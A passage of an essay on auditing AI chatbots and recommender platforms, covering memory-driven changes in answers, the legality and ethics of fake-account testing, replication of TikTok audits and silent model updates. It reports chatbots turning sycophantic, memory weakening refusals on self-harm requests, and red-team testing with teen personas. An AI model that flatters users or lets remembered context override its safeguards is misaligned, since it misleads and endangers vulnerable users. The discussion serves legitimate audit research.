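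Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit said it got similar results on the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and companies had raised similar ones before. In early 2024, journalists and academics tested five models through APIs and found many inaccurate answers about voting. Meta and Google said that their consumer chatbots would do better, and Anthropic said that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that when the journalists put six of the questions to the consumer versions, Meta AI linked to a government website every time and Gemini suggested a Google search. The objection was therefore correct for those two companies.

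ChatGPT and Claude were only partly better than their API versions. Asked whether someone could vote in Texas in a "MAGA" hat, both explained that state law bans campaign clothing near polling places, which the API versions had got wrong. But neither ever directed voters to the information site its maker had promised to use. Anthropic blamed bugs for the delay in doing so.

The non-profit therefore gave the right kind of answer in 2026, but readers will find it hard to assess "comparable" without both error rates and the number of questions behind each. Suppose Claude had got 30 of 90 questions wrong through the API and 8 of 30 wrong on the website. The rates, 33% and 27%, look similar, but with so few questions the website's true error rate could be anywhere from 25 points lower to 12 points higher than the API's. Auditors can avoid this argument by testing every question through both the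 API and the website from the start and publishing each set of results separately.

Wrong answers through the API would matter even if the website were perfect, because voters can get them from any app that another company has built on the model without adding its own safeguards. The finding would apply to those apps, not to Claude's website.

### What happens when real users ask the same question

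The website tests so far used new accounts, temporary chats or accounts with memory switched off. Real users have chat histories, and the answers they get may differ from one user to another. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology team studying this question for elections thought it was too early for definitive conclusions.

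In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested more ordinary questions. (Angelina Wang is not the Jennifer Wang who led the comparison of benchmarks.) They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted the same 13 prompts into their own accounts and returned the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, without any user history.

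Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies, and real users got more varied answers than the API version gave to all nine. When asked about companies, the API version recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, while real users got Tesla 35% of the time and Patagonia 37%. On one medical exam question, the answers real users received included all four options, only one of which was correct.

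The team also tried three ways of simulating a history:

- **A random past conversation.** The researchers put a real person's earlier chat, taken from a public collection of chatbot logs, in front of the question.
- **A relevant past conversation.** A search program chose the old chats that had most to do with the question, as some memory features do.
- **A written profile.** The model received a short description of the person asking.

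The two kinds of past conversation produced less varied recommendations than real users got. The written profile generally produced the most varied ones, more so than real users got. That makes it the most promising of the three for an auditor who wants varied answers, but variety alone doesn't make a simulation accurate, because a chatbot could recommend 50 different films to simulated users and a different 50 to real ones.

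The design cannot show how much of the variety came from memory, because real users' chats differed from the API calls both in user history and in everything else the websites add. Later work found a gap even with memory off. Asking each participant to repeat the prompts in a temporary chat without memory would have helped separate the effect of memory from the other differences. The models are also old now, and current memory features may behave differently.

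An auditor who keeps repeating a test on a blank account may never see some of the answers that users with a history receive. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini each of 514 exam questions ten times without a history and ten times with different random past conversations as a simulated history. For 23% of the questions, at least one answer given with a history never appeared without one.

### Stored details can weaken safety behaviour

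Memory can also affect whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models the histories of ten invented users, which covered ordinary matters such as hobbies, work and plans. They combined five models with five memory programs, each retrieving three stored details for every request. They then sent harmful requests from existing safety tests and compared each model's results with and without memory.

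The overall share of harmful replies rose in all 25 combinations. The smallest increase was from 23.1% to 26.8%, with GPT-4o mini, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%, with DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the sharpest changes were in replies to requests about self-harm. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 5% of these requests without memory and to between 11% and 17% with it, depending on the memory program. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%.

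Guo and colleagues call the cause "intent legitimation," meaning that harmless details make a request seem innocent when the model would otherwise refuse it. In their example, a model that remembers someone's hiking trips mistakes a dangerous request about fire for a question about campfires.

To see which details matter, the team added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as depression, loneliness or money trouble. Harmful replies became more common mainly when the theme matched the request, and stayed level or fell when it did not. Auditors who save effort by giving every test account the same bland history could therefore miss harmful replies. For example, weeks of conversation about feeling worthless might change a chatbot's answers to a depressed user in ways that a history about gardening may not.

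These were research programs attached to models, not the memory features of ChatGPT or Gemini, and a company could add safeguards that these programs lacked. An automatic detector classified replies as harmful or not.

Memory can also make a chatbot agree with what a user already believes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 200 cases in which a stored belief might lead the model to agree with the user instead of answering truthfully. On average, the seven models tested failed in 96.5% of cases. The cases were meant to provoke this failure, but the rate still suggests that the models had little resistance to it. Sorting the memories by topic lowered the rate only to about 95%.

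The same team found that details from one part of a user's life intruded on the answer to an unrelated question in 56.2% of the cases designed to test for this. When the researchers gave the model fewer memories, keeping only those closely related to the question, the rate fell to 24.4%, but the share of cases in which the model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 23.3% to 71.3%.

Users describe both benefits and drawbacks of chatbot memory. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), seven disabled participants welcomed a chatbot that remembered their condition, because they no longer had to explain it each time. Another participant, who used the same assistant for nutrition and mental health, asked it for a place to have dinner with a friend, and the assistant replied that the suggestion did not fit the diet.

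In mental-health conversations, the chatbot has to judge when an old disclosure matters. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists ways it can get this wrong, such as keeping an old label of anxiety when the symptoms have clearly changed. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes remembering a disclosure from using it at the right moment. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot in March that she once took an overdose, and in June she asks how many painkillers are safe to take at once. The question would be routine on an account with no history, but a good chatbot would connect her two messages. An auditor who has switched memory off can't find out whether it does.

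### Testing fresh and long-used accounts

Auditors usually have good reasons to switch memory off. Doing so prevents carry-over between tests, gives every chatbot the same starting point, and lets another team repeat the work. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats for this purpose, and acknowledge that they therefore could not test their suspicion that memory reinforces delusions. A blank account also represents some real people, such as a teenager opening a chatbot for the first time, but not someone who has talked to one every night for months, who may well be more at risk.

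An auditor can test both with a version of the twin accounts that feed auditors use:

1. **Create matching accounts.** Every account has the same stated age, subscription and settings, with memory left at whatever the service's default is for that age.
2. **Build the histories.** Over several weeks, one group of accounts holds conversations that fit the persona, such as talk of loneliness and poor sleep. Another holds equally many conversations about neutral subjects, such as cooking. The neutral group shows whether any change comes from what the user disclosed or merely from having a history.
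3. **Open fresh accounts just before the test.** Companies may update a chatbot while the histories are building, so results from fresh accounts in week one would be no use as a comparison in week six.
4. **Send every account the same test on the same day.** Each account takes the test once, because the test itself may enter its memory.
5. **Repeat with memory off.** Some of the long-used accounts take the test with memory and past chats disabled. If they then behave like fresh accounts, memory probably caused the difference.

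The test should include requests that a chatbot should refuse from anyone, and also requests that it should treat more cautiously because of what the user disclosed, like the question about painkillers. Without the second kind, the audit could find the harms of memory but not its benefits.

Building account histories takes a lot of work. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to 5% of fresh accounts and 15% of long-used ones. To put that difference two standard errors from zero, the auditor needs about 70 accounts in each group. If each history takes 20 conversations, the two groups with histories need 2,800 conversations before the test begins. The histories will still differ, because the chatbot's replies vary and it may store different details from the same script. The auditor should save any list of memories the service displays, so that readers can see what each account had apparently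 retained.

For questions that are safe to ask, auditors could save money by recruiting real users, who already have chat histories. Each volunteer could ask the chatbot the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary one, and the difference between the answers would show what that person's history had changed. Questions about poor sleep or whether to confront a friend would be enough to measure flattery.

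An auditor can still use the API to run thousands of conversations and then repeat a random sample on the website, including conversations in which the chatbot behaved well. Rechecking only the failures would reveal only where the API makes a chatbot look worse than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as sycophantic on the website as through the API, but it would have passed many of the API tests, and those conversations would not have been rechecked.

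## When is it acceptable to deceive a platform or a chatbot company?

To learn how a chatbot's website responds to a 13-year-old, an auditor usually has to open an account with a false birth date and write as a child. The company has not agreed to this, and its terms of use may well forbid it. Researchers have told similar lies for half a century to expose discrimination, and many of them think a test can't be fair if the company knows who is running it. Critics object that the deception also burdens people outside the company, and that spammers and rivals could use the same excuse.

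### Why testers hide who they are

*The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) describes a housing test from the early 1970s. Pairs of observers posed as couples with the same backstory and visited 25 American apartment houses that were advertising for tenants. Landlords told 80% of the white couples that an apartment was available, but told fewer than half of the minority couples the same. No landlord would have volunteered this to a researcher, and a couple who were told nothing was available could not have known what the landlord told the next couple.

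The landlords in housing discrimination tests never consented. Researchers lied to them and took up their time with tenants who did not exist. Researchers often don't tell the people they test afterwards, and telling them can also do harm, since someone who turned down a minority applicant might feel distress or face legal trouble. Social scientists generally accept such tests because they consider the risk minimal and often have no other way to document discrimination. A chatbot auditor who relies on this precedent therefore has to show both that the risk is small and that an honest method would not work.

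Christian Sandvig, whose list of audit designs is still the standard one, argued in a 2021 talk that online audits are easier to justify than housing tests. According to Urman and colleagues, he reasoned that a housing test takes up a noticeable part of a landlord's working day, while a large platform would probably not notice the extra traffic from an audit.

Krafft and colleagues compare the danger of open testing to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised the test stand and ran differently there than on the road. A platform that knew which accounts belonged to auditors could also treat them differently. This could happen without any plan to cheat, since a chatbot company's staff who know that a newspaper is testing suicide prompts this week will naturally look at the newspaper's accounts first. But the argument only justifies hiding which accounts belong to the auditor.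 The auditor could still announce that it will test a chatbot this year without saying when or from which accounts, just as restaurants know that inspectors may come at any time.

### What fake accounts cost other people

Sandvig recalls a company comparing data collection on its platform to walking into a shop and digging a hole in the floor "for scientific purposes". The comparison exaggerates the damage, but the company is partly right, because a stranger who decides alone that a good cause overrides the owner's rules is asking for a lot of trust.

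An audit can also harm other users. The YouTube audit by Haroon and colleagues played videos ten million times just to train its accounts. If YouTube counted all of these views and a fifth went to each political category, an audit of whether YouTube promotes very-right videos gave those videos two million views. YouTube may discard automated views, but an outside auditor can't confirm that it does. Likes and follows from an audit's accounts could do more harm, because a recommender system may use them to choose videos for real people with similar records.

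Advertisers also pay. If an audit loads 50,000 advertisements at $10 per thousand, advertisers spend $500 showing them to software. All these costs are trivial for an audit with six accounts, like the TikTok advertising audit by Solarova and colleagues, but they may not be for one with a hundred thousand, so a team should work them out before it starts.

Critics also worry that propagandists and data brokers, who run fake accounts too, could claim a research exemption. Facebook had particular reason to be nervous, because the data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had come through an academic's personality quiz. A representative of one large platform told Urman and colleagues that the company did not object to researchers scraping its data, but kept its ban to stop competitors and other commercial users. A workable exemption therefore has to depend on something a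 data broker could not easily fake.

### What American courts have decided

Breaking a website's rules used to carry a risk of criminal prosecution in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization". Two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to create fictitious job seekers and jobs on sites such as LinkedIn and Monster to test whether the sites ranked candidates differently by race or gender. With Sandvig and others, they sued the government in 2016 to establish that the study would not be a crime.

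In *Sandvig v. Barr* (March 2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The court reasoned that these terms are long, changeable and often hidden in small print, so they give people poor warning of what could send them to prison. It added that letting companies define crimes through their terms risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction", and that courts should read ambiguous criminal laws narrowly. Because it found the plan legal under the CFAA, the court dismissed the case without ruling on whether the Constitution protects such research.

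The researchers had also found a way to deceive the company's software without deceiving job seekers and employers. Every fictitious profile and job posting would state that it was not real, but the ranking algorithm would presumably treat it like any other.

*Sandvig* protects auditors less than its reputation suggests. It does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out, and the court noted that breaking a site's terms may still have consequences under civil law. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* (2020) lists what remained unclear, including whether a company can withdraw permission by letter and what determines the limits on a logged-in user. The second question matters for chatbot audits because tests of a teenager's account take place behind a login.

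The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer did not violate it when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though his employer prohibited the purpose of the search. But the justices left open whether a limit written only into a contract or policy can make access unauthorized. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms, though a later administration could withdraw that policy. For an ordinary persona audit, a lawsuit or the loss of an account is now more likely than prosecution.

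Researchers can lose access to a platform and face legal threats even if they don't create fake users. New York University's Ad Observatory asked real Facebook users to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Wagner and Nix (2021) reported in *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* that Facebook accused the researchers of scraping in breach of its terms, disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its APIs. According to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, the company had sent the team a cease-and-desist letter around the time the researchers found that some political advertisements lacked labels showing who had paid for them.

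Facebook said that an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. Samuel Levine, who then headed the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". Facebook later retracted its claim about the order, according to Euronews (2021). Privacy was still a fair question, since a browser extension can collect more than its users realise. But the project weakens any argument that auditors could avoid retaliation just by being open.

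In 2023, X sued one of its critics, the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), for breach of contract and violation of the CFAA, among other claims. CCDH had scraped posts from ten reinstated accounts and estimated that the accounts would earn X up to $19 million a year from advertising. X also accused CCDH of using another organisation's login to access data held by a social-media analytics company. X said that the loss of advertisers resulting from CCDH's actions had cost it at least tens of millions of dollars.

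In *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*, Judge Breyer (2024) threw out the claims and wrote: "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He dismissed the contract claim under a California law that lets courts quickly dismiss weak lawsuits aimed at free speech on public issues. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of loss the CFAA covers, such as technological harm to its data or computers.

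The contract claim depended largely on what CCDH could have foreseen. At a hearing before the ruling, Breyer said that when CCDH accepted Twitter's terms in 2019, it could not have predicted that a new owner would let banned accounts return, Courthouse News reported. *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, questions this reasoning because a party can break a contract and cause real harm even if circumstances have changed since it signed.

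X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that two judges seemed sceptical, one about the contract damages and the other about holding non-profits liable for publishing true information. The appeal court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. Even if CCDH wins, the decision may not protect every chatbot auditor. X sought damages for losing advertisers who left after reading a report. A chatbot company whose staff had spent days reviewing feigned suicide threats could point to a loss that the deception itself caused and that the auditor could easily have foreseen.

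### How legal risk decides which platforms get audited

A company can deter auditors without winning in court. X pursued another watchdog, Media Matters, with defamation claims in several courts for 15 months before the group tried to bring the cases together, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). X's original complaint concerned something close to a sock-puppet audit. X alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large brands, and had kept refreshing the feed until advertisements appeared beside extremist posts. Researchers usually debate in journals whether a persona is realistic, but Media Matters needed lawyers to defend its test.

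Large organisations can sometimes take the risk of deceiving a company, but a doctoral student on a temporary contract can't. Urman and colleagues report that university lawyers tend to advise against collecting data, while ethics boards often say the matter is outside their competence. Neither gains anything by approving a risky project. Researchers then go ahead without formal approval, and if a company retaliates, the university may not defend them. Early-career researchers usually have less institutional support than senior academics, and may also depend on a visa.

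Companies likewise have little reason to relax their terms. TikTok's terms allowed scraping for non-commercial purposes in 2021 but banned all scraping by the end of 2022. One platform told a member of Urman's team that automated data collection was fine, then declined to put this in writing for a journal because its legal department advised against it.

The published record is therefore a biased sample of platforms. Suppose two chatbots are equally dangerous to teenagers, but one company ignores auditors and the other threatens them. If ten teams test the first chatbot and one tests the second, the first will look worse because more people have examined it. Readers of a review of many audits should ask which companies are missing. Urman and colleagues make a similar point about hiring, policing and visa decisions, where outsiders often cannot access the algorithm and audits are rare or absent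 despite the higher stakes.

### Who is on the other end of a chatbot conversation?

The main ethical objection to housing tests is that testers lie to landlords and waste their time. This objection does not apply to most chatbot audits, because only software receives the persona's messages. Auditors will have to reconsider this if chatbots turn out to have interests of their own.

In the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, people were the target of the deception. In 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, revealed that Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than a thousand comments written by language models. Some of the accounts posed as people such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive the comments were, so changing strangers' minds under a false identity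 was the purpose of the experiment. An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project beforehand, which suggests that review alone is not much of a safeguard.

A chatbot auditor doesn't manipulate anyone in this way, but people can still read the conversation without the auditor knowing. Smith (2025) reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that contract workers read users' conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve the chatbots. When OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that trained staff would review signs of acute distress in chats from a teenager's linked account and could alert the parents. It was also working out when to contact emergency services.

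Liao and colleagues used suicidal personas to hold 960 conversations with the public versions of chatbots. If one in twenty went to a reviewer who spent ten minutes on it, the 48 reviews would take eight hours, during which a real teenager's messages might have to wait. This harm is modest compared with the value of finding a dangerous chatbot, but it falls on the people the audit is meant to protect.

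An auditor who wants to test alerts to parents can control both the teenager's account and the parent's, so that no real parent receives a message about an invented overdose. If a member of the company's staff or an emergency operator gets in touch, the auditor should immediately say that nobody is in danger. Outsiders should not test whether a company sends the police to someone's door, because only the company can run that test safely, with the emergency services informed in advance.

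The company may also train its model on the persona's messages. A few hundred messages about invented crises are unlikely to change a model trained on vast amounts of text, but the company could correct only the model's answers to the auditor's prompts, which would make the next audit easier to pass if it reused them. Where a service lets users opt out of training, auditors should normally opt out and report that they did.

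Auditors can easily overlook how the tests affect the people who run them. 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), a Chinese account of tests that Meta commissioned on rival chatbots, quotes a contractor who saw many things on the job that they wished they hadn't. Even in an automated audit, someone has to read a sample of the conversations to check the scores. Auditors planning to test sexual role-play with a child persona also need legal advice first, because such material can be illegal in some countries even when it is written fiction.

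Publishing the results can create further risk. Readers need transcripts to judge whether a persona was realistic, but if a chatbot explained how to hide an eating disorder, anyone who reads the transcript can learn how. An auditor can publish the user's messages, the scores and most of each reply, remove the usable details, and share the complete version with other researchers on request. Most readers then can't check the removed passages themselves, so someone outside the team should confirm that they contain what the auditor says.

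### Does it matter that Meta was testing its rivals?

In June 2026 WIRED revealed that Meta's contractors had tested competitors' chatbots. According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* (2026), the firm Covalen managed the project under the internal name Cannes. Hundreds of contractors created accounts with ages under 18 on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, sent the chatbots prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still active in April 2026.

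WIRED examined 3,748 of the prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. In one prompt, a pregnant 13-year-old asked where to buy pills. Two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED said the material did not cross into soliciting child abuse images or illegal obscenity, but one former contractor said colleagues had feared they might be generating such material.

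Meta called the tests, which used fake children's accounts, responsible, industry-standard practice and said that it doesn't train its models on the results of such benchmarking. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said a long project of this kind fell outside what people usually mean by standard evaluation, and called it a "governance gray zone where safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices". Character.AI said the tests had broken its terms. Google said it had not approved them, and that its own checks showed Gemini following its policies.

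Meta's account and its critics' can both be true, at least in part, though The Next Web concludes otherwise. A company might study its rivals' failures both to make its own chatbot safer and to gain an advantage, much as a car maker buys a competitor's car and takes it apart.

Some questions have the same answer whatever the auditor's motive. If ChatGPT gave a supposed 13-year-old instructions for getting pills, that finding holds no matter who posed as the child. The time taken from bystanders doesn't depend on motive either. If one in a hundred of the 45,000 prompts took a human reviewer ten minutes, the rivals' staff lost 75 hours, and they would have lost as much if a charity had sent the prompts.

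Motive does affect what happens to the findings. Meta told none of the three companies about the tests, so if its contractors found a chatbot giving dangerous advice to children, the finding stayed in a spreadsheet while children kept using the product. A public-interest auditor would have warned the company or published the result. Outsiders can check whether a tester reported what it found but can't verify its motive, so reporting is a better test of a legitimate audit than the tester's stated purpose. Meta's project fails that test, even though its methods closely resemble those of academics and journalists. The project is also awkward for Meta because, as Facebook, it had shut out researchers who were publishing what they learned.

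### What the terms allow and what a safe harbour would change

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's terms prohibit unsolicited safety testing, attempts to bypass safeguards and the use of outputs to build competing models. Google forbids attempts to bypass its safety filters, and Character.AI bans harmful, exploitative and illegal content. A tester who keeps rephrasing a request that Gemini has refused is plainly trying to bypass a filter, but one who asks it for diet advice while posing as a 14-year-old may not be, though the false age could break another rule. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing appears to cover both kinds of test on ChatGPT, even when the questions are mild.

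A safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. After the Ad Observatory affair, the Knight First Amendment Institute called on Facebook to write an exception into its terms for research that protects privacy and serves the public interest. Krafft and colleagues want governments to require platforms to let accredited scientists run automated accounts, provided that the accounts don't manipulate other users. They also want to ensure that neither terms of use nor other rules can make honest audits a crime. Sandvig goes further and wants a right to audit that platforms cannot restrict through their terms.

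*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI companies. Many technology firms already promise not to sue people who find and responsibly report security flaws. The paper proposes that AI developers extend that promise to tests of how their models behave, and stop closing the accounts of good-faith researchers. Auditors need both protections, because a promise not to sue doesn't help them finish a test if the company closes their accounts. But a voluntary promise covers only the companies that make it, which may not be the ones that most need auditing.

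The hardest choice in designing a safe harbour is who decides which researchers qualify. If companies decide, they can exclude their critics. If a government accredits researchers, it may favour universities over journalists and small charities, though these have found many of the problems. Accreditation also carries a risk that the platform will learn which accounts belong to the accredited team and treat them differently, as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. One solution is for researchers to register the project with an outside body and keep their accounts secret from the platform until the test is over.

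### Conditions that both sides could accept

Defenders want to surprise the company, and critics want limits and some way to tell an auditor from an impostor. These aims are compatible if the auditor deceives the company only for a fixed period and leaves a record that others can check. An audit would then meet these conditions:

1. The auditor explains why volunteers, an API or an openly announced account could not answer the question.
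2. The deception is aimed at the software. Where other users might come across a fake profile, it carries a notice, and any person who responds to a feigned emergency hears the truth at once.
3. Before starting, the auditor estimates the views, advertisements and hours of staff time the test will use up, and runs no more accounts or conversations than the statistics require.
4. An ethics board or another outside body approves the plan and holds a dated copy, to which the auditor adds each account as it opens. When the test ends, the company receives the list so that it can remove the false data and check what happened. A spammer who claims afterwards to have been doing research will have no such record.
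5. The company gets the evidence of any dangerous failure promptly, and has a fixed period to respond before publication. It cannot veto the report.
6. Testers know what they will be reading, can stop without losing pay, and have someone to talk to.
7. The published transcripts leave out details that could help someone hurt themselves or others.

In return, the company would agree not to sue over the broken terms or close the accounts while the test is running. Some companies will refuse, and an auditor may then have good reason to go ahead without permission. Keeping to the other conditions will make it much harder for the company to portray the auditor as a spammer or a spy, though it will not guarantee a win in court.

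## Can an audit be repeated, and how long do its findings hold?

A dated record helps an auditor show that fake accounts served a research project, and other researchers need one to check the findings. People who ask whether an audit is reproducible may want to know whether another team can run the same code, whether that team would get the same result today, or whether the result will still hold in a year. The answers can differ. A team may rerun the original code and get a different result because the platform has changed, and a finding may stay true long after the code has stopped working.

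### Redoing two TikTok audits

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports a Bratislava team's attempt to repeat two earlier sock-puppet audits, chiefly the one by Boeker and Urman. The team ran its bots in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman ran theirs. The project took about nine person-months of work over five months.

The team spent much of that time rebuilding things the earlier researchers could have supplied. Boeker and Urman had published code, but parts were missing, including a description of the database, and the team had to work them out from the rest. The other audit's paper linked to a code repository that the team could not open. The papers left out details such as how long a bot should watch a video, and sometimes contradicted the code. In some of the original scenarios, bots watched a smaller share of each video they supposedly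 liked than of the other videos, which gave TikTok the wrong signal.

The team rewrote the code and ran 17 scenarios, most of which paired a control account with one that differed in a single respect, such as liking videos about pets. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The team repeated some scenarios with new accounts soon afterwards and reached the same conclusions, so the results held over a short period. However, the results differed from the older study's in two main ways.

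The new audit reported more noise. Accounts that behaved identically had feeds that were only 10% similar, compared with 35% in the original audit. The team concludes that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse, but the two figures appear to be on different scales. Boeker and Urman measured how many posts the two accounts had in common. The new figure is the average similarity between the hashtags of every video in one feed and those of every video in the other. By that measure, the videos within a single account's feed were only about 20% similar to one another, so two accounts with exactly the same feed would score around 20%, not 100%. The drop from 35% to 10% is therefore weak evidence of how much TikTok changed.

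The results also differed on which action changed a feed most. In the earlier audits it was following a creator, but in 2025 it was watching. The team then used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of its bots. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for non-bot accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared normally. TikTok may therefore have ignored the bots' likes and follows, in which case the audit compared watching with two actions that had no effect. However, bots that liked videos on their chosen topics did start to receive more of them, though only after about 1,000 videos, which suggests that their likes had some effect.

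### Which causes can auditors fix?

TikTok banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned bots so quickly that the team gave up there. Some bans may have been avoidable, because the team used proxy servers to make bots appear to be in a particular country, and some of those servers were really somewhere else. The table sorts the obstacles by what an auditor can do about them.

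| Obstacle | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Missing code or instructions | Publish everything, and ask someone outside the team to run it first |
| No list of the videos shown | Save and share the list, so that others can tell a new algorithm from a new supply of videos |
| Topics tied to one event, such as a sports tournament | Include topics that will still exist in three years |
| Proxy servers in the wrong country | Check each one before use |
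| Likes that the platform may ignore | Request an account's records after a short trial, before the main audit |
| New page layouts, advertisements and live streams | Adapt the code each time, and record the changes |
| New videos and a new algorithm | Repeat the audit, since nothing can bring the old system back |
| Bans and barriers to opening accounts | Very little without the platform's cooperation |

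Most of the first five obstacles would disappear if auditors were more careful, but the last is much harder to overcome. *Hidden struggles of auditing social platforms*, a blog post from the same institute, KInIT, explains that creating a TikTok account requires a smartphone. Simulating phones in software is cheaper than buying dozens of them, but platforms look for simulated phones because spammers use them too. A platform may also impose a "shadow ban", which hides an account's activity from other users while the account appears to work normally.

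### An audit that may have changed its target

TikTok's recommendations may also change because of an audit. In the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation, published in July 2021, a bot that lingered on sad videos watched 224 videos in 36 minutes, after which 93% of what it saw was about depression. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, tried to repeat this in November 2021 as part of a Finnish journalistic investigation. Aarne's version watched for almost six hours and saw only two videos about depression, the first at around the 700th video. Two Finnish bots with no interests saw six and four such videos over the same number of videos. Bots given an interest in politics, school, cooking or frisbee golf also did not clearly see more videos on their subject than the other bots did.

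Aarne guessed that TikTok had reacted to the *Journal*. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing people a run of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups. The subjects and the timing fit this guess, although the announcement did not mention the *Journal* and came after most of Aarne's tests.

The Finnish result is weak evidence of a change. The depression bot ran once, through a connection in Atlanta, without logging in, because TikTok required an American phone number. It used the website, and the *Journal* had not published its methods in enough detail for anyone to copy them exactly. Later audits also found strong personalisation on TikTok, including the one in which US politics soon filled most of the feed. If TikTok did change its system in 2021, the change either did not last or did not cover every subject.

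If Aarne is right, the *Journal*'s finding stopped being true because the investigation led the company to fix the problem. A failed replication can therefore mean that the first audit was wrong, that the second was flawed, or that the company changed its system in response. Auditors can tell these apart only if the first audit was recorded in detail.

### How a chatbot changes under the same name

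Unlike an auditor of a feed of new videos, a chatbot auditor can repeat a test with exactly the same input. The replies will still vary by chance, so a second team should compare failure rates rather than individual replies. A team that holds only ten conversations could easily miss a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten, and might wrongly report that the original finding did not replicate.

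Companies also change their chatbots without saying so. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and is not publicly disclosed. It may alter the model itself or only one of the layers around it.

The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. An auditor who tested ChatGPT on Saturday 26 April would have described a version that was in use for less than a week. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same, and OpenAI had released five major updates under it in about a year.

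OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. Its own checks also missed the model's sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a small user trial looked good, and although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Outside auditors might have noticed the change sooner if they had repeated a few conversations every week using an anxious or angry persona.

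Auditors discover some changes only by luck. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a project that asked chatbots the same questions every day through their websites. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days in September it gave August. Its answers to the other questions changed on exactly those days. Chatbots are unreliable about their own training, but the simultaneous changes suggest that Anthropic was using a different model or configuration under the same name.

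An auditor who uses an API can often request a dated version of a model, which is meant to stay fixed. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine companies they examined offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the company's published safety tests. Setting a "seed", which makes the model's random choices repeatable, doesn't solve this, because a changed model can give different replies with the same seed.

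Even when the model stays the same, a change in what it searches can alter its answers. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) reports tests of a question-answering system before and after its developers rebuilt its search index. In a sample of 50 questions, answers changed in meaning 9.5 percentage points more often than chance variation between runs would explain.

### Audits repeated in 2025 and 2026

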